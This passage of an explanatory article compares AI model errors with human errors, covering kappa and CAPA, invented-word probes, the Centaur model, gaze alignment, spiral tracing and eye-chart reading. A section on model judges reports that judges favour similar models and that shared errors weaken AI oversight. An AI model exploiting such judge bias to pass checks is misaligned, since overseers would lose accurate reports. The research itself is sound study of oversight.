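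The same model may also answer the same question differently between runs, because it usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. Even so, *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that five identical requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accuracies up to 7 percentage points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its labels for between 16 and 37 per cent of the 43 video clips in repeated runs, depending on the set-up. A model's κ with people can therefore depend on which run the researchers used.

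A model's errors also depend on the wording of the prompt, so a list of errors collected with one prompt may not hold for another. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested four chat apps on eye charts of letter Es pointing left, right, up or down. Adding a rule for working out the direction raised Grok's accuracy by 25 points in its default mode, but Claude's accuracy was 8 points lower with the rule.

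Macaques can't read, so there are no macaque recordings to compare with language models. Comparisons with the brain have to use people, usually in an fMRI scanner.

### When one model checks another

Many developers now use one language model to mark another's answers. If the two make the same mistakes, the judge may approve wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted κ to study this problem. Their measure, CAPA, uses the same formula as κ, except that two models agree on a multiple-choice question only if they choose the same option. If n is the number of options and a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies, then

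expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 four-option questions right. They are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 30, and on 12 of those 30 they choose the same wrong option. For κ, all 80 of these questions count as agreements, and κ is 0.58. For CAPA, only the 62 questions on which the models choose the same option count. The expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41, so CAPA is 0.35.

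The second term in the formula assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any wrong option. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option. Two models that both choose it will seem unusually alike, much as shared difficulty can raise κ between observers with different methods.

CAPA can also use the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. The observed agreement is then the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities, and a model's accuracy becomes the average probability it assigns to the right option. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model assigns 0.49 and 0.51 to two options, and another assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, but their agreement is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.50, which reflects how close the models are.

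Under this version of CAPA, identical models can get a low score because they are uncertain. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to the right option and 0.4 to the wrong one on every two-option question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0.

To see why shared errors matter for a judge, suppose a model and its judge would each get 80 out of 100 questions right. If their errors are independent, the judge would miss only four of the 20 questions the model missed. If κ is 0.5, it would miss 12. The judge might still reject the model's answers to some of those 12 if its own wrong answers are different, so for this purpose it makes sense to count only matching errors, as CAPA does.

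Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated CAPA from the chosen options, and the judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). For example, one large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41).

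Part of that correlation comes from accuracy, because a capable judge resembles other capable models and also gives them high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. This is good evidence that judges favour similar models, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove similarity is the cause. To prove that, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

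Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may differ. If the trend continues, models will become less useful for checking one another at the same time as people find it harder to check them.

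Differences between models also help in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models improved by an average of 7.4 percentage points and gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar at the start.

### Guessing what invented words mean

When researchers compare a language model with people, the model may have already seen the questions or similar ones. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using invented words that follow Italian spelling but have no meaning. People still have intuitions about such words because parts of words carry hints about meaning. In English, for instance, several words that begin with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", relate to light.

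The human answers came from an earlier study by Gatti and colleagues. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, a different 60 people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 questions. Chen and colleagues put the same questions to five language models three times each, with two prompts, and compared each model's majority answer with every person's choice.

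| | Choosing between invented words | Choosing between real words |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 48.5–58.8% | 44.3–59.7% |
| fastText | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The table gives the rate of agreement with individual people. fastText is an older and much simpler model that derives a word's meaning from the short strings of letters in it. When the options were real words, five of the ten combinations of model and prompt agreed with people significantly more often than chance. When the options were invented words, only one did, and one such result in ten tests could easily be luck.

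These rates look less poor given how much people disagreed with one another. A typical question split people about 71 to 29, so even a model that always gave the majority's answer would have matched individuals only about 70 per cent of the time. fastText came fairly close to that limit when the options were invented words.

The language models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all three runs on only 16 to 60 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, prompt and experiment. Coin flips would do so on 25 per cent. o4-mini ranged from 16 to 32 per cent, so for many questions it had no stable answer to compare with a person's. Still, its majority answer matched people's choices between real words significantly more often than chance, so its answers weren't purely random.

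Random sampling can't explain all of this inconsistency. Chen and colleagues ran Minerva, a model trained largely on Italian, with settings that always choose the most probable word, and it still gave three matching answers on only 49 to 58 per cent of the questions. Changes in question order between runs and some invalid answers may have contributed. Greater consistency didn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to people's. When GPT-4o was prompted to answer as a native Italian speaker, its rate of matching answers for invented words rose from 32 to 60 per cent, but its agreement with people was still not significantly better than chance.

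The researchers then asked whether the models relied on the same hints as people. They used fastText to measure how strongly the letters favoured one option, and checked whether models agreed with people more when the hint was stronger. Only DeepSeek-R1 did, and only in the experiment with real options. The models that did match people may have relied more on what they had learned about real words. But with only 50 questions in each experiment, the test could have missed a modest effect.

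One possible reason is that language models process text in chunks, chosen mostly by how often they occur, rather than letter by letter. GPT-4o splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian ending for small things, but it splits "silargloipe" into four fragments that give no useful hint. Chen and colleagues also suggest that most of the models were trained on too little Italian. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

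### A model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to train a language model to make the same choices as people. They collected the transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They then added new weights to Llama 3.1 70B (0.15 per cent as many as it already had) and trained those weights to predict each choice from the text of the experiment up to that point.

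Binz and colleagues tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whom they had left out of the training. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which they had built one.

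It also predicted choices in experiments unlike those in its training. One was a gambling game with three options, when none of the training games had three. Another used logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. The typical probability on the logic questions was 0.19, compared with 0.15 for Llama, so the training helped, but the model was still far from predicting people's answers reliably.

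Predicting a person's next choice can be easier than behaving like a person. If someone playing two slot machines switches machines once in every ten plays, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 90 per cent of the time. But the same model would never switch if it played the game itself. Binz and colleagues knew about this problem, so in several tasks they had Centaur make the choices itself and fed those choices back to it. They report that it behaved much like people, for instance in how it explored the options in a two-machine game called the horizon task.

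*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well on tasks from its training but reproduced their behaviour poorly, including the effect that the horizon task was designed to measure. Centaur also did badly on a card-sorting test outside its training, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. It kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

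Jeffrey Bowers, who had criticised the use of prediction scores for vision networks, also tested Centaur with his colleagues. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their original claim before the work appeared in a journal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that interpreting such a model's performance requires carefully examining what it was trained on.

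The critics make the stronger case about strategy. Researchers trained Centaur to match people's choices, so a good match shows that the training worked. Models that use quite different methods can predict people equally well after such training. The results on new kinds of experiment are more informative because they rule out simple memorisation. But they still only test predictions of the next choice, and the card-sorting test suggests that a model can predict choices well without following rules as people do.

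### Brain match and behavioural match

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made Centaur more like the brain. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a game about finding rewards. Linear models predicted brain activity better from Centaur's internal values than from Llama's, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data.

In this case, a closer match to people's choices came with a closer match to their brain activity, as it did for the vision networks that Linsley and colleagues trained to rely on the same parts of a picture as people. But Centaur's training included other versions of the same game, so the improvement may not extend to other tasks. The improvement might also mean only that quantities such as the latest reward became easier to read out of the model. That would help predict brain activity whether or not the model used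 those quantities as a person does.

The two kinds of match did not go together in models that describe pictures. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four such models, pairing each of two encoders, which process the picture, with each of two decoders, which write the caption. They recorded how much weight each model gave to each part of 200 pictures and compared this with where 49 people looked while describing the same pictures.

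The choice of decoder accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how well the models matched people's gaze, and the choice of encoder for 9 per cent. When the researchers used the same kind of weights to predict brain scans, the encoder mattered most. A developer who picked the parts that best matched the brain might therefore not get the model that best matched people's gaze.

Even a good match to gaze could be misleading. Models with an LSTM, an older type of decoder, reached 81 to 89 per cent of the agreement between two people, while those with a transformer, the type used in most current language models, reached 47 to 74 per cent. When the task changed from describing the scene to saying what a person in it was paying attention to, the LSTM models shifted their weights less than people shifted their gaze, and the transformers shifted theirs more. These were small models built for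 the study, and where people look is only indirect evidence of how they reach an answer. Still, the study shows that neither brain scores nor behavioural tests can replace the other.

### Errors that repeat but aren't human

A model can be highly consistent with itself yet fail at tasks where people succeed. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to list, in order, the colours of eight dots along a spiral. They made the task harder by adding turns, which brought neighbouring parts of the line closer together.

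| | Accuracy, widely spaced | Accuracy, closely spaced | κ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98.6% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% | 0.78 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0.64 |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 1.0% | 0.96 |

Hong and colleagues ran each of six models three times and found that κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. They interpret this as a sign that the errors are systematic. But they calculated κ over all the spirals together, and if a model does well on easy spirals and badly on hard ones, its runs will agree for that reason alone. If the errors had been independent within each of the three levels of difficulty, κ would still have been about 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.64 for GLM-4.6V.

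The wrong answers are stronger evidence. When a model failed on the same spiral in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so random errors would almost never match. In most models, a typical error on closely spaced spirals was to jump from one turn of the line to the next.

An overseer trying to find these errors would have done much better to study the models' own earlier mistakes than people's. People made almost none, so their mistakes would not have helped.

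Hong and colleagues also applied linear readouts to the activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at each dot. With no other lines nearby, the model traced every path correctly, and a readout predicted the colour of the next dot 57 per cent of the time. With two other lines nearby, the model's accuracy fell to 28 per cent and the readout's to 37 per cent, but another readout still identified the current dot every time. The activity therefore still held information about the current dot but less about where the line went next, which fits the model's errors well. With only one other line nearby, however, the next-dot readout's accuracy fell to 48 per cent while the model still traced 98 per cent of the paths correctly, so a weaker signal in the activity didn't always lead to wrong answers.

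Reasoning at length before answering gave most of the models only limited gains, but it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the hardest spirals by 55.5 points. Its written reasoning on those spirals described sorting the dots into rings instead of following the line. A model's stated reasoning is a separate kind of evidence and has its own limits, since the models in this study could also describe the correct tracing procedure and then fail to carry it out.

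### What people expect from a model's answers

A model can do something difficult and still fail badly at an easier task of the same kind, which we wouldn't expect of a person. In its default mode, Claude read 98.7 per cent of the letters correctly on eye charts that mixed different directions, and every letter on a chart where all the Es pointed down. When all the Es pointed up, it got none right and mostly reported that they pointed down. Anyone who had seen only the first two results would have expected a perfect score on the third chart.

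An overseer who checked only whether Gemini's answers were consistent would have missed how often it was wrong. In its default mode, Gemini gave every letter the same label on 96 per cent of the charts where all the Es pointed the same way, as a reliable reader would, but its accuracy across all the charts was only 43 per cent. Comparing several models worked much better in this study, because a model's agreement with the majority answer tracked its accuracy almost perfectly. But that only works if most of the answers are right, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that capable models may increasingly be wrong on the same questions.

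Testing a model's parts separately can also give an overseer false expectations about the whole model. Most vision-language models join a network trained on pictures to one trained on text, with an adapter that translates between their representations. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model can fail to recognise something that both networks have learned, if the paired pictures and text used to join them did not include it.

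Gideoni and colleagues trace the problem to differences between pictures and text. A linear adapter can translate perfectly only if relationships between concepts carry over from one network to the other. If the text network represents a zebra as a horse plus stripes, for example, the picture network must do the same. They tested simpler relationships of this kind, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right concept was among the ten closest more than 75 per cent of the time in every text network, but less than 45 per cent in every picture network. They conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

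That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The mathematics rules out a perfect linear translation, but an approximate one may be good enough for many tasks. Some of the relationships tested, such as the one between a country and its capital, are also hard to show in a handful of photographs. Models whose two networks matched better had fewer of the known failures, but this is a correlation, and the better-matched networks may have had other advantages.

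### Which measure tests which claim?

The overseer's assumption combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of test:

| Claim | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs on the same inputs as people | κ or CAPA on the same questions, with repeated runs | Different methods that find the same questions hard |
| It uses the same evidence | Inputs that separate one cue from another, or changes to the model's internal activity | Cues that nobody thought to separate |
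| Both will remain true on new inputs | The same tests on new kinds of input, new prompts and new versions | Kinds of input that nobody has tried |

For the first claim, decision-variable correlation is a useful addition when there are only two possible answers, but neither it nor κ is very informative if people make almost no errors, as with the spirals.

The invented words are one test of the second claim, because Chen and colleagues measured how often models and people agreed and also checked whether a particular hint affected that agreement. Brain scores test the claim much less directly, because they don't show whether the model uses the information it shares with the brain.

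A score on a fixed set of questions cannot establish the third claim, but researchers could test the overseer's expectations directly. They could show people some of a model's answers, ask them to predict which new questions it will get wrong, and compare the predictions with the results. If people who had seen the answers predicted no better than people who hadn't, the first group would have learned nothing useful from the answers, however human the model's errors looked on average.

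An overseer may not need a model to fail like a person if its failures are predictable in some other way. Someone who knew that Claude tended to read upward Es as downward could watch for that mistake, even though few people would make it. But such knowledge may apply only to the conditions in which the overseer gained it. In the chat app, Claude's accuracy was lower with the rule for working out directions than without it. When Claude received the same charts through its programming interface, it read 98.6 per cent of the letters correctly with the rule and 50.1 per cent without it.
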